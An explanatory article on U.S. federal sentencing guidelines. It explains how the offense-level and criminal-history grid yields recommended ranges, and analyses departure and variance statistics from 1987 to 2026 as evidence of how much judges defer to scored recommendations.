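# Departures from Sentencing Guidelines as Evidence on Human Deference to Scored Recommendations

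## How a sentencing grid produces a recommended range

Sentencing guidelines are rules for turning the facts of a criminal case into a recommended punishment, usually a range of months in prison that a judge finds on a points grid. Federal judges in the United States have used such ranges since November 1987, and many states have their own grids. For about seventeen years, federal judges had to stay inside the range unless they could give a legally recognized reason for leaving it. Since the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *United States v. Booker*, they have only had to calculate the range and take it into account. Sentencing commissions have counted the sentences that fall outside the range. These counts are evidence, relevant beyond criminal law, on whether people follow scored recommendations they receive for decades and whether that changes once they are free not to.

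Before the grid, federal judges had broad discretion to choose sentences from very wide statutory ranges, and the Parole Commission later decided when each prisoner was released. Offenders with similar crimes and records could serve quite different terms. Congress responded by passing the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. According to *Federal Sentencing* (2025), a primer by the U.S. Sentencing Commission's staff, the Act abolished the Parole Commission and created the Sentencing Commission, an expert body within the judicial branch. The Sentencing Commission has up to seven voting members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. At least three must be federal judges, and no more than four may belong to the same party.

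Congress let the new U.S. Sentencing Commission set the numbers but fixed some features of the guidelines in advance. They had to be neutral as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status. They also generally had to leave out education, job record and family ties when recommending prison terms. The Commission's *Introduction, Authority, and General Application Principles* (2025) describes this last limit as binding on the Commission and not on the sentencing court. So a judge today has information that the score omits by design, and may sentence outside the range without thinking that anyone scored the case badly.

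The Act also limited the width of each range. The maximum may exceed the minimum by no more than 25 percent or six months, whichever is greater. For a range running from *m* to *M* months, that is:

*M* − *m* ≤ max(0.25 × *m*, 6)

The six-month and 25 percent limits on the width of a range are equal when the minimum is 24 months, since a quarter of 24 is six. The six-month limit applies to lower minimums and the 25 percent limit to higher ones. At the severe end of the grid, the ranges run from 360 months to life.

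### From facts to a box on the table

The federal calculation has two inputs. The first is the offense level, a score from 1 to 43 for the seriousness of the crime. The scorer finds the guideline that covers the statute of conviction and takes the base offense level from it. The scorer then adjusts for specific offense characteristics, which are aggravating and mitigating facts specific to that type of crime, such as the amount stolen or the presence of a weapon. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) counted 298 of these characteristics in the Manual and removed 26 that had not applied in any case for five years. Other adjustments apply across types of crime, for the defendant's role in the offense, a vulnerable victim, or obstruction of justice. A defendant who accepts responsibility, typically by pleading guilty early enough, has the offense level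 reduced by two or three. The third level requires a motion from the prosecution.

The second input is the criminal history category, from I to VI. Each earlier prison sentence of more than thirteen months adds three points, one of at least sixty days adds two, and a shorter one adds one. Sufficiently old convictions and several kinds of minor offense are not counted. A total of 0 or 1 puts the defendant in category I, 2 or 3 in category II, and so on up to category VI, which begins at 13 points.

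The offense level determines the row of the grid, and the criminal history category determines the column. The 43 rows and six columns form what the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) calls a "258-box grid". Each box gives a guideline range, with a minimum and a maximum in months.

### A bank robbery, scored

Take a man who walks into a bank, opens his jacket so that everyone in the lobby can see the pistol in his belt, aims it at nobody, and leaves with $8,000. He pleads guilty promptly to one count of bank robbery, and the prosecutor brings no separate firearms charge. Six years earlier he served a nine-month sentence for something else. Under the robbery guideline in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the edition in force since November 1, 2025, his score builds up like this:

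| Step | Levels | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base offense level for robbery | 20 | 20 |
| Property of a financial institution | +2 | 22 |
| Firearm brandished | +5 | 27 |
| Loss of $20,000 or less | 0 | 27 |
| Acceptance of responsibility | −3 | 24 |

Under the guidelines, "brandishing" a weapon means displaying all or part of it, or otherwise making its presence known, in order to intimidate someone, so the open jacket is enough. The nine-month sentence adds two criminal history points, which puts him in category II. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), level 24 in category II gives a range of 57 to 71 months. That 14-month spread is about as wide as the Act allows, since the limit here is a quarter of the minimum, or 14.25 months. The statute for the offense permits any sentence from no prison time to 240 months.

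These inputs are ordinary. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Robbery Offenses* reports that in fiscal year 2025, 28 percent of robbery sentences carried the increase for a bank or post office, and 62 percent carried one for a weapon or a death threat.

Small changes in the facts can change which box applies. With a realistic toy in place of the pistol, the weapon adds three levels instead of five, and the range falls to 46–57 months. If he points the real gun at a teller, it adds six levels, and the range rises to 63–78 months. If he goes to trial and loses the credit for accepting responsibility, the range is 78–97 months. His record matters as much: the same robbery carries a range of 51–63 months in category I and 100–125 months in category VI. The ranges in neighboring boxes also overlap, so a sentence of 65 months would be within the range whether or not he had aimed the gun.

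Each additional offense level raises the minimum sentence by roughly the same percentage, not the same number of months. In category II the minimum goes from 57 months at level 24 to 108 at level 30 and 210 at level 36, nearly doubling every six levels. The same fact therefore adds more months in a more serious case. Without the pistol this robber would be at level 19, with a minimum of 33 months, so the five levels for the gun raise the bottom of his range by 24 months. For a category II defendant already at level 29, the same five levels would raise it by 71 months, from 97 to 168.

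The Commission revises the Manual about once a year, so the thresholds in this example may change. Under the amendments it sent to Congress in 2026, effective November 1, a robbery loss adds a level only if it exceeds $25,000. The amendments also place the grid in a new section, which incorporates the existing table, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Options* (2026). Neither change would affect this man's range.

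A grid of this kind counts as a scored recommendation because it uses fixed rules to convert recorded facts about a case into numbers and gives a suggested decision to the person who makes the actual one. Two people who enter the same facts should reach the same range, whether they calculate it on paper or by machine.

### Who scores, who disputes and who decides

A federal probation officer does the first calculation. The officer interviews the defendant, investigates the offense and the defendant's background, and writes a presentence report. The report contains the proposed score, the resulting range and any grounds the officer sees for a sentence outside that range. The officer may also confidentially recommend a particular sentence to the judge, so the judge sometimes has two recommendations.

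The prosecution and the defense must receive the report at least 35 days before sentencing, and either may object to its facts or its interpretation of the guidelines. They may also have settled some of the inputs in a plea agreement. About 97 percent of federal defendants plead guilty, so in the typical case no jury has heard the facts used to assign points.

The judge resolves any remaining disputes by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), and may rely on hearsay that a trial court would exclude, provided it is reliable enough. Uncharged conduct can also add points. In an example from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, a judge who finds that a bank robber brandished a toy gun must add three levels, even though the indictment did not mention a weapon. Since 2024 the guidelines have excluded most conduct of which a federal jury acquitted the defendant.

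This apparently mechanical procedure still requires judgment. Until the 2025 revision, courts disagreed about how to score a robber who pointed a gun at someone. Some treated it as brandishing and others as a more serious use of the weapon, and some added a further increase for physically restraining the victim. *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect*, a post on the law blog The Federal Docket, reports that essentially the same act could add five to eight levels. In the robbery above, adding five levels gives a range of 57–71 months, and adding eight gives 78–97. Federal judges are in this respect unusual recipients of a score, because they rule on its inputs before deciding whether to follow the recommendation.

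After the judge announces a sentence, the court records on a standard form whether the sentence fell inside the range and, if not, why. The court sends that form to the Commission within 30 days, along with the judgment and the presentence report. Most knowledge about federal departures comes from these documents. In fiscal year 2024, judges sentenced 61,678 defendants under the guidelines.

### Where the first ranges came from

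The U.S. Sentencing Commission based the numbers in the first Manual partly on sentences that judges were already giving. The drafters used about 10,000 presentence investigations, the criminal statutes, and the Parole Commission's guidelines and statistics to work out which distinctions had mattered in practice and what the average sentences had been. The Commission's *Historical Introduction to the Guidelines Manual* (2025) reprints the introduction in which the first commissioners explained their policy choices. The Commission followed that introduction with a supplementary report on the guidelines' background and empirical basis in June 1987.

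Where the Commission set a range at the level judges had already been using, a judge who never opened the Manual would still sometimes impose a sentence within it, and that sentence would be counted as following the guidelines. Some sentences therefore agreed with the guidelines from the start, so agreement in the later record does not by itself show deference.

It is harder to say how many earlier sentences would have fallen within the recommended range, because an average can sit where few actual sentences do. If one judge used to give 40 months for a certain robbery and another gave 88, the average of 64 falls within a range of 57–71, but neither judge's sentence does. The more sentences varied in the past, the fewer of them a narrow range around the average would have included.

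The Commission did not follow past practice for every crime. Congress had directed it to raise penalties for many types of cases, including serious white-collar crime and violent crime. By the time the first guidelines appeared, Congress had also enacted mandatory minimum sentences for several common drug and firearms offenses, and the Commission took those minimums into account when it set the ranges. The built-in agreement between the ranges and past practice is probably weakest for these crimes.

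### Leaving the range

Suppose the judge in the robbery case thinks 48 months is enough, which is nine months below the bottom of the range. That sentence is a departure in the general sense of the word because it lies outside the range. Whether the judge may impose it, and what it is called, depends on the year of sentencing.

From 1987 to 2005 the federal guidelines were presumptive, meaning that a judge had to follow them unless there was a legally sufficient reason to depart. A reason was sufficient if the Commission had provided it as a ground for departure, or if the case involved a circumstance "of a kind, or to a degree, not adequately taken into consideration" when the Commission wrote the guidelines. A departure in the narrow federal sense was a sentence outside the range on one of these grounds. A judge who found nothing unusual about this robber but thought 57 months too long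 for an ordinary bank robbery could not lawfully impose 48 months.

A judge may decline to follow advisory guidelines, which some states call voluntary. The federal guidelines have been advisory since *Booker*, but the judge must still calculate the range correctly and treat it as "the starting point and the initial benchmark". The judge then turns to 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a), the general sentencing statute, which calls for a sentence sufficient, but not greater than necessary, to serve the purposes of punishment. If the judge settles on 48 months because of those wider considerations, the sentence is a variance.

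For two decades judges could use departures, variances or both in the same case, and they increasingly relied on variances. In November 2025 the Commission removed departures from the Manual, leaving a two-step procedure in which the judge calculates the range and then applies the statute. The Commission intended the change not to affect outcomes, so facts that had once justified a departure could now justify a variance. The Manual still provides for reductions that require a motion from the prosecution, chiefly for substantial assistance, which is help in investigating or prosecuting someone else. If the robber had received his 48 months for testifying against an accomplice, the sentence would be classed as government-sponsored and would be weak evidence of whether the judge agreed with the grid.

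## What a departure rate measures

In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), 51.5 percent of federal sentences fell inside the guideline range. Many of the other 48.5 percent were government-sponsored, like the 48 months the robber received in return for testifying, so 48.5 percent is not the rate at which judges rejected the recommendation.

### Who asked for the sentence

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* sorts 66,036 cases from 2025 by where the sentence fell. For sentences below the range, it also shows whether the prosecution initiated, proposed or agreed to the lower sentence. Adding up its rows gives four groups:

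| Sentence | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range | 33,979 | 51.5% |
| Below, government-sponsored | 16,636 | 25.2% |
| Below, not government-sponsored | 12,282 | 18.6% |
| Above | 3,139 | 4.8% |

Slightly more than half of the sentences outside the range were below it and had the prosecution's support. Of these, 5,423 were reduced for substantial assistance. Another 4,012 came from early disposition programs, in which prosecutors in some districts offer shorter sentences to defendants who plead guilty quickly, mostly in immigration cases. In the remaining 7,201, the prosecution supported a lower sentence for some other reason. In all of these cases, the judge had a second recommendation, from the prosecutor, and followed it at least in part.

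Some of these judges probably disagreed with the range too. A judge who would have gone below it anyway has no need to state that disagreement when the prosecutor is already asking for a lower sentence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 through March 2026, gives a hint of how common this is. The court cited at least one other reason for the sentence in 1,259 of the report's 2,284 substantial-assistance cases.

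Unsponsored sentences below the range and sentences above it are the best available measure of how often judges override the recommendation on their own initiative. Together they made up 23.4 percent of cases in 2025, less than half of the apparent departure rate of 48.5 percent.

Even this figure is approximate. In more than a fifth of the 11,349 unsponsored variances below the range, the defense moved for a lower sentence and the prosecution did not object, which is close to agreement. The 12,282 unsponsored cases include 1,520 that the Commission counted as unsponsored because the court's paperwork did not show who had asked for the sentence. The prosecution moved for the higher sentence in 470 of the 3,139 cases above the range. Judges acting without a motion or plea term accounted for 62 percent of the upward variances but about 20 percent of the unsponsored downward ones. Most judges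 who go below the range have heard a lawyer argue for it, so they are choosing between a score and a competing proposal.

The within-range group is also mixed. In a binding plea, the parties agree on a sentence or a range, and the judge can only accept or reject the deal. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, such pleas accounted for 1,779 of the 15,366 within-range cases that courts reported on the form introduced in November 2025.

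Published summaries often lead with the variance rate instead. The Federal Docket's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Releases 3rd Quarter Data* (2025) reported that courts were varying from the guidelines "in nearly a third of all cases". That matches the full-year variance rate of 31.2 percent, but the prosecution had sponsored 6,338 of those 20,577 variances. The variance rate also leaves out every departure in the narrow federal sense, which the Commission counts among "sentences under the Guidelines Manual", a category that made up 68.8 percent of cases in 2025. Depending on the definition, judges therefore followed the guidelines in 51.5, 68.8 or 76.6 percent of cases that year. The last figure treats only apparent overrides as failures to follow them.

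### How the caseload moves the rate

The within-range rate averages over very different kinds of crime, so it can change when prosecutors bring a different mix of cases, even if no judge changes behavior. Immigration cases affect the rate most because they are numerous and usually end in a sentence within the range. In 2025 they made up 37.7 percent of all cases, and 69.8 percent of them received a sentence within the range. Without them, the rate was 40.3 percent.

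Part of the difference may be mechanical. Many immigration sentences are short, with a median of four months in the first half of fiscal 2026, and no judge can go below the grid's lowest range of 0 to 6 months.

Repeating the calculation for other years roughly tests how much the caseload contributed to the recent fall and recovery in the within-range rate. The 2024 figure is exact and comes from that year's edition of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. The 2020 and 2021 figures are estimates based on the overall rates and immigration's share of the caseload, which was 41.1 percent in 2020 according to the Commission and 29.6 percent in 2021 according to The Federal Docket. The estimates assume that the gap between immigration and other cases was between its 2024 value of 24 points and its 2025 value of 30.

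| Fiscal year | Within range, all cases | Immigration share of cases | Within range, without immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50.4% | 41.1% | about 38–40% |
| 2021 | 42.8% | 29.6% | about 34–36% |
| 2024 | 45.7% | 29.8% | 38.5% |
| 2025 | 51.5% | 37.7% | 40.3% |

On these assumptions, the shrinking share of immigration cases explains about 3 of the 7.5 points that the rate fell in 2021. The estimate depends on the assumed gap between immigration cases and others, but the change in caseload is very unlikely to explain the whole fall. That would require the within-range rate to have been about 66 points higher for immigration cases than for others, more than twice the gap in 2025.

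The within-range rate recovered in two phases. It rose 2.9 points between 2021 and 2024, when the share of immigration cases hardly changed, so that rise must have come from something else. It rose another 5.7 points from 2024 to 2025. If we split that second rise using the average of the two years' rates and shares, about 2.1 points came from the larger share of immigration cases, 2.4 points from a higher within-range rate among those cases, and 1.2 points from all other crimes.

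Judges imposed 5,941 more within-range sentences in 2025 than in 2024, and 5,925 of those were in immigration cases. Outside immigration, the number barely changed, from 16,556 to 16,572. The within-range rate for non-immigration cases rose because there were fewer of them.

The rate of agreement with the guidelines in immigration cases rose by 7.1 points, mostly because a smaller share of defendants received early disposition departures, a prosecutorial discount. That share fell by 5.4 points over the same year, from 18.5 to 13.1 percent, as the number of these departures changed little while the caseload grew by more than a third. The share of immigration cases with a variance hardly changed, from 14.5 to 14.2 percent. The higher rate of agreement therefore does not show that judges had become much more deferential.

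Removing immigration cases only partly corrects for changes in the caseload, because the remaining cases also change from year to year. But it is a simple check, and here it eliminates much of the apparent return to the guidelines.

### Agreement and influence

Even if every case were the same and every sentence were the judge's own choice, the departure rate would only measure how often decisions agree with the recommendation, for whatever reason. Whether people defer to a score depends on its influence, which is how much the decision would change if the recommendation changed and the facts did not.

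A simple model shows how far apart these can be. Let *v* be the sentence the judge would choose without any recommendation, *r* the recommendation, and *w* the weight the judge gives it, from 0 for a judge who ignores it to 1 for a judge who adopts it outright. The sentence is then:

*s* = (1 − *w*) × *v* + *w* × *r*

Suppose a judge thinks the bank robber from the earlier example should serve 30 months. The recommendation is a range, but the model uses a single number for it. For a lenient judge, the bottom of the range, 57 months, is a reasonable choice. If the judge gives equal weight to both numbers, *w* is 0.5 and the sentence is 43.5 months. The Commission would record this as a sentence below the range, even though the recommendation added 13.5 months to it.

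Even at *w* = 0.9, when the judge has moved nine-tenths of the way toward the grid, the sentence is 54.3 months, which is still outside the range. In this version of the model, the lenient judge's sentence falls within the range only at *w* = 1, so the count of departures would be the same whether the grid had moved such judges a long way or not at all.

Now suppose a judge never looks at the grid and thinks this robbery deserves 60 months. Here *w* is 0, and the sentence falls within the range of 57 to 71 months by coincidence. If the Commission halved the range, this judge would still impose 60 months.

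The same problem affects whole courts. Two hypothetical courthouses sentence many robbers like this one, and the midpoint of the range, 64 months, stands for the recommendation. In the first, judges ignore the grid and sentence according to their own views, which are spread evenly from 50 to 78 months. In the second, judges' views are spread evenly from 36 to 92 months, but each judge moves halfway toward 64, so their sentences are also spread evenly from 50 to 78 months. Both courthouses have a within-range rate of 50 percent. Because their sentences have the same distribution, no statistic calculated from those sentences alone could show which courthouse's judges are influenced by the guidelines.

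A change in the recommendation for the same crime would distinguish the two courthouses. If the middle of the range dropped by ten months, sentences in the first courthouse would stay the same, while those in the second would fall by five months. Studies that measure influence need such a change, or an experiment that creates one.

The model is too smooth in at least one respect, because judges seem to stop at the edge of the range more often than it predicts. Outside immigration cases, 48 percent of the within-range sentences whose position the U.S. Sentencing Commission could classify in 2025 were exactly at the guideline minimum. A weighted average would not often land on that exact month. Many judges may have wanted to go lower but stopped at the edge, which would mean the range strongly influenced them. But the guideline minimum may also be a customary sentence for an ordinary guilty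 plea, and in drug cases a mandatory minimum may have prevented the judge from going lower.

### How far outside the range

A sentence one month below the range and a sentence five years below it each count as one departure, so the size of the gap is a useful second measure. For a below-range sentence, the Commission subtracts the sentence from the guideline minimum and often reports the difference as a percentage of that minimum. Our robber's 48 months would be nine months, or 16 percent, below the minimum.

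Typical cuts are larger than that. Among downward variances in 2025, the median reduction was 17 months, or 33.3 percent. For substantial-assistance departures, the median was 37 months, or 50 percent. For robbery variances, it was 21 months, but a smaller percentage, 21.5 percent. Means are higher than medians because some defendants with very high ranges receive very large reductions. The mean downward variance was 30 months.

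The size of a reduction also varies with whether the government sought it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that in the first half of fiscal 2026, reductions the government sought for reasons other than substantial assistance or early disposition had a median of 22 months, or 40.5 percent. For reductions the government did not seek, the median was 13 months, or 31.8 percent. Judges thus tended to stay closer to the range when they went below it without a government request. The two groups contain different crimes and defendants, so this comparison does not show how much a government request added to the reduction in any given case.

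An upward variance can look small in months but large as a percentage. The median upward variance in 2025 was nine months, but that was 42.9 percent of the top of the range, because more than half of those sentences were in immigration cases with low ranges. The percentage calculation excludes life sentences and cases in which the guideline minimum is zero or life, because no sensible percentage exists for them.

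In the model, the gap equals (1 − *w*) × (*r* − *v*), so it depends on both how much the judge disagrees with the recommendation and how strongly the judge resists it. A nine-month cut from 57 months could come from a judge who thought 48 months was right and ignored the grid, one who thought 39 was right and moved halfway to 57, or one who thought 30 was right and moved two-thirds of the way. The size of a departure helps describe the defendant's outcome, but even a small departure does not by itself show how much the recommendation influenced the judge.

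### Breaks in the series

Comparisons over many years are also difficult because the Commission has changed its categories. *Sentences Relative to the Guideline Range by Each Primary Offense Category*, a table for fiscal year 2006, divides sentences above the range into four columns, according to whether the court relied on a departure ground, on *Booker*, on both or on neither. The 2025 tables have two categories for these sentences, upward departures and upward variances, and the 2026 report has one main category for all of them. A researcher can add the older columns together to get a comparable total, but cannot follow any one column across the whole period.

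In 2018 the Commission began to classify cases by type of crime according to the guideline the court had applied. If a court applies several guidelines, the Commission now uses the one that produces the highest offense level, so a defendant convicted of both fraud and money laundering goes into whichever category scored higher. In all its analyses, the Commission also began to cap every sentence at 470 months, the value it had long used for life imprisonment.

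The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes the new crime categories as the principal change. They make it risky to compare rates for specific crimes across years, such as the rate for fraud cases in 2010 and in 2020. The cap can affect average sentence lengths and the average size of departures. But neither change moves a sentence into or out of its range, so the overall within-range rate should be much less affected. The case-mix comparison above uses only years after 2018.

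Amendment 836, which removed departures from the Manual in November 2025, causes a more serious break in the overall rate over time because it also changed how courts handle early disposition programs. Until then, a defendant in such a program received a departure, and the sentence counted as outside the range. Judges now apply the discount as an adjustment before looking up the range.

Suppose a man convicted of illegally reentering the country has a range of 15 to 21 months, and the early disposition adjustment lowers that range to 6 to 12 months. The judge imposes 10 months. The Commission would have counted this sentence as below the range in September 2025 but within the range in December 2025.

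The new reports divide sentences into those within the range, those above it, those reduced for substantial assistance, and all others below it. They no longer distinguish departures from variances, but subcategories still show whether the government sought a lower sentence and whether the court applied the early disposition adjustment. The preliminary figures for the first half of fiscal 2026, five of whose six months came after the amendment, look like this beside the two previous years:

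| Sentence | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the range | 45.7% | 51.5% | 59.1% |
| Below, government-sponsored | 29.2% | 25.2% | 18.6% |
| Below, not government-sponsored | 21.2% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| Above | 4.0% | 4.8% | 4.4% |

Without early disposition cases, the within-range figure would be 54.1 percent instead of 59.1 percent, so the reclassification accounts for up to two-thirds of the apparent rise since 2025. Its share may be slightly smaller because neighboring ranges overlap, and a few of those sentences might also have fallen within the old, higher range. The immigration share of the caseload also grew again, to 40.7 percent.

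The share of cases that look like a judge's own override is much steadier. Unsponsored sentences below the range and sentences above it together made up 25.1 percent of cases in 2024, 23.4 percent in 2025 and 22.3 percent in early 2026. The 2026 figure could be too low. The new report has a separate subcategory for early disposition defendants whose sentences fell below even the adjusted range, but it doesn't show who asked for the further cut. The table above counts all 780 of these cases as government-sponsored. If judges had made all of those cuts on their own initiative, the share would be 24.7 percent, slightly higher than in 2025.

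## Federal departures while the range was binding, 1987–2004

For more than a year after the federal guidelines took effect in November 1987, many judges refused to use them. Around 200 district judges held the new system unconstitutional, while more than 100 upheld it. The objectors argued that Congress had delegated too much lawmaking power to the Sentencing Commission, and that placing the Commission in the judicial branch, with sitting judges as members, violated the separation of powers. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by eight votes to one in *Mistretta v. United States* in January 1989, and the judges who had ruled against the guidelines then had to apply them.

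In fiscal year 1991, 80.6 percent of federal sentences fell inside the range. Many judges had recently objected to the guidelines, so that figure is weak evidence that they trusted the score. They were following a rule, and a court of appeals could reverse them if they broke it.

### What it took to leave the range

The statutory test, quoted earlier, allowed a departure only for a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered. The Commission could therefore have prevented most departures by declaring that it had considered everything, but it chose not to, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2003 report to Congress, *Downward Departures from the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*. It told judges to treat each guideline as covering a "heartland" of typical cases and to consider departing when the conduct differed significantly from the norm. It ruled out a few grounds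 completely, including race, sex and religion. Others, such as family ties, were "not ordinarily relevant" but could count in an exceptional case.

If the bank robber from the earlier example had gone to the police the next morning and handed back the money, his lawyer could at least have argued that the case fell outside the heartland.

Judges who departed had to state the specific reason, but many did so only loosely. The Commission examined 120 cases from fiscal 2001 in which the court had departed because the criminal history score overstated the defendant's record, and found an explanation of how or why it did so in only 21. Another 219 forms reported a downward departure and gave no reason. The Commission worked from the forms, so it may have missed fuller explanations that judges gave in open court.

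The defendant could appeal a sentence above the range, the prosecution could appeal one below it, and either could appeal a mistake in applying the guidelines. A judge who calculated the range correctly and stayed inside it therefore faced little risk of reversal.

### The decline to 2001

The Commission's 2003 report gives these shares for each fiscal year:

| Fiscal year | Within range | Substantial assistance | Other downward departures |
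|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 80.6% | 11.9% | 5.8% |
| 1992 | 77.4% | 15.1% | 6.0% |
| 1993 | 75.3% | 16.9% | 6.6% |
| 1994 | 71.7% | 19.5% | 7.6% |
| 1995 | 71.0% | 19.7% | 8.4% |
| 1996 | 69.6% | 19.2% | 10.3% |
| 1997 | 67.9% | 19.2% | 12.1% |
| 1998 | 66.3% | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| 1999 | 64.8% | 18.8% | 15.8% |
| 2000 | 64.4% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| 2001 | 63.9% | 17.4% | 18.1% |

The remainder are upward departures, which dwindled from 1.7 percent to 0.6 percent.

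The share of sentences within the guideline range fell by nearly 17 percentage points in ten years, even though the guidelines remained binding. More than half of that decline had occurred by 1994, almost entirely because of departures on prosecutors' motions for substantial assistance. After 1994, these departures leveled off and then became slightly less common, while other downward departures more than doubled.

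Prosecutors also had a large part in that second phase, though many members of Congress saw it as judges escaping the guidelines' constraints. The Commission estimated that the government initiated about 40 percent of the "other" downward departures in 2001, or 3,996 of 9,985. It counted the cases in which the court cited a plea agreement, an early disposition program or the defendant's consent to deportation, plus about a quarter of those citing general mitigating circumstances. Together with substantial assistance departures, these made up 24.6 percent of all sentences, or about two-thirds of those outside the range.

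The true share was probably higher. The Commission could determine the government's position in only half of the 658 departure cases it reviewed, but the government had expressly supported at least some of the grounds for departure in 77.5 percent of that half.

There is no matching estimate for 1991, so we can only set limits on the prosecutors' share of the growth. Below-range sentences rose by 17.8 points over the decade. If the government initiated none of the "other" departures in 1991, it was responsible for 12.7 points of that increase. If it initiated all of them, it was responsible for 6.9. On these figures, judges acting without a government request added about 5 to 11 points.

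Immigration cases account for much of the rise as well. Federal courts sentenced 2,300 immigration offenders under the guidelines in 1991 and 10,457 in 2001. Over the same period, the rate of "other" downward departures in these cases rose from 2.8 to 35.6 percent, apparently largely because of early disposition programs along the Mexican border. Multiplying the departure rate by immigration's share of the caseload in each year suggests that immigration cases produced about half of the national increase. When the Commission left out the five southwest border districts, the rate still rose from 5.8 to 10.4 percent, an increase it called "unmistakable".

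Districts also departed at very different rates under the same binding rule. In 2001 the rate of these departures was 1.4 percent in the Eastern District of Kentucky and 62.6 percent in Arizona. Districts with low rates kept them throughout the decade. Some other district figures are less reliable because courts did not always submit their paperwork. The Commission lacked the statement of reasons for 70.7 percent of cases from the Central District of California. Missing forms cannot plausibly explain a gap of 60 points, though differences in caseload and in prosecutors' programs explain some of it.

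### *Koon*: more deferential review

If fear of reversal kept judges inside the range, departures should have increased when reversal became less likely. The first chance to test this came in June 1996, with *Koon v. United States*. A jury had convicted two Los Angeles police officers of violating Rodney King's civil rights by beating him. The district judge sentenced each of them to 30 months, though the range started at 70.

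Before *Koon*, several courts of appeals reviewed decisions to depart *de novo*, without deferring to the trial judge. The Supreme Court told them to reverse only for an abuse of discretion, reasoning that district judges see far more guideline cases and can better judge which ones are unusual. It also held that a judge could rely on any ground the Commission had not ruled out altogether, as long as the facts took the case outside the heartland.

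The raw numbers suggest that judges responded to the decision by departing more often. "Other" downward departures rose by 2.6 points in the four years to fiscal 1995 and by 7.4 points in the next four. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* (2025), a retrospective on federal sentencing policy, attributes a measurable increase in departures directly to the decision.

The timing makes it doubtful that *Koon* drove the rise in departures. The departure rate rose 1.9 percentage points in fiscal 1996, one of the biggest yearly increases, but more than eight months of that year came before the decision. The Commission dates the acceleration to 1994. Between 1994 and 1996, the departure rate in immigration cases rose from 7.2 percent to 22.7 percent, and the number of those cases doubled. Outside the border districts, the overall rate grew at substantially the same pace before and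 after *Koon*. The Commission had also amended the Manual in November 1994 to allow departures for a combination of circumstances, although the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Final Report on the Impact of United States v. Booker* (2006) found little if any effect from that change.

*Koon* may still have had an effect. A gradual effect could be hard to distinguish from the existing upward trend, and departures might have leveled off without the decision. But the national series has no visible break in 1996, and much of the increase had started earlier, which is hard to explain if *Koon* caused all of it.

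### The PROTECT Act: stricter review and reports to Washington

The PROTECT Act, enacted on April 30, 2003, was mainly a law about crimes against children, but an amendment named after Representative Tom Feeney made departures harder in every kind of case. As the Congressional Research Service's *The PROTECT (Amber Alert) Act and the Sentencing Guidelines* (2005) explains, the amendment replaced the deference of *Koon* with *de novo* review. Courts of appeals now had to decide for themselves whether the ground for a departure was lawful and whether the facts justified it, although they still deferred to the trial judge on its size. Trial judges had to put specific reasons for a departure in the written judgment and, if it was reversed, could not give a new reason for the same result.

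For kidnapping and sex offenses involving children, the Act allowed downward departures only on grounds specifically listed in the Manual or for a defendant's help to prosecutors. It also required the Commission to make downward departures substantially rarer. In October 2003, the Commission responded by banning several grounds, such as gambling addiction, and restricting others.

By late 2003, a district judge deciding whether to depart had to consider scrutiny from the Justice Department and Congress as well as review by the court of appeals. The Attorney General would have had to report each downward departure not based on substantial assistance to the judiciary committees of Congress within 15 days, with the judge's name, unless the Justice Department adopted its own policy within 90 days. Attorney General John Ashcroft issued one on day 89. His memorandum told prosecutors to oppose unjustified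 departures and to report specified kinds to headquarters within 14 days, including improper departures that had become prevalent with a particular judge. Congress could also demand the case records that courts sent to the Commission.

The Commission's two reports make it possible to separate sentences with some claim to conformity, because they were within the range or had the prosecution's support, from judges' own departures in either direction:

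| Period | Within range or government-sponsored | Other departures, up or down |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2001 | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| October 2002 to April 2003 | 90.6% | 9.4% |
| May 2003 to June 24, 2004 | 93.7% | 6.3% |

After the Act, departures without government support fell by a third. In fiscal 2004, judges went below the range without the government's support in about 5 percent of cases, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission describes as the lowest level since the early 1990s.

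The decline had begun before the Act, however. If the rate had kept falling in a straight line from the first two periods, it would have been roughly 8.4 percent in the third, about two points above the actual figure. That gap is a crude estimate of the Act's effect, partly because the Commission improved its method of identifying government-sponsored cases in fiscal 2003, and some of the apparent earlier decline may come from better sorting. In November 2001 the Commission had also rewritten the guideline for illegal reentry and deleted a note that invited departures. The Act itself took effect in stages, and constitutional limits on retroactive punishment kept some of its restrictions from applying to older crimes.

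Even with those reservations, the PROTECT Act appears to have affected departures more than *Koon* did. The drop was quick and occurred in the departures the Act was meant to reduce. The cause can't be isolated from these data because stricter appellate review arrived along with fewer lawful grounds for departure, more paperwork, more combative prosecutors and congressional scrutiny of individual judges. Any of these could have discouraged judges from departing.

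The rate of government-sponsored departures barely changed. Ashcroft had announced that the government would request or accept downward departures only rarely, but they made up between 21.2 and 22.4 percent of cases in each quarter of fiscal 2004 before the Supreme Court next intervened. About 72 percent of sentences fell within the range, eight percentage points more than in 2001.

### Comparing judges instead of years

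A before-and-after comparison of national rates also reflects everything else that changed at the same time. Fischman and Schanzenbach (2011), in *Do Standards of Review Matter?*, partly avoided this problem by comparing judges with one another. They reasoned that strict review should make judges' decisions more similar, because lenient and severe judges have to satisfy the same court of appeals. When review becomes deferential, judges have more room to follow their own views, so their decisions should differ more.

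Suppose, with invented figures, that under strict review Democratic appointees depart in 10 percent of cases and Republican appointees in 8 percent, and that under deferential review the rates are 16 and 11 percent. A surge in immigration cases might have raised both rates, but it would not easily widen the gap from two points to five if the two groups have similar caseloads.

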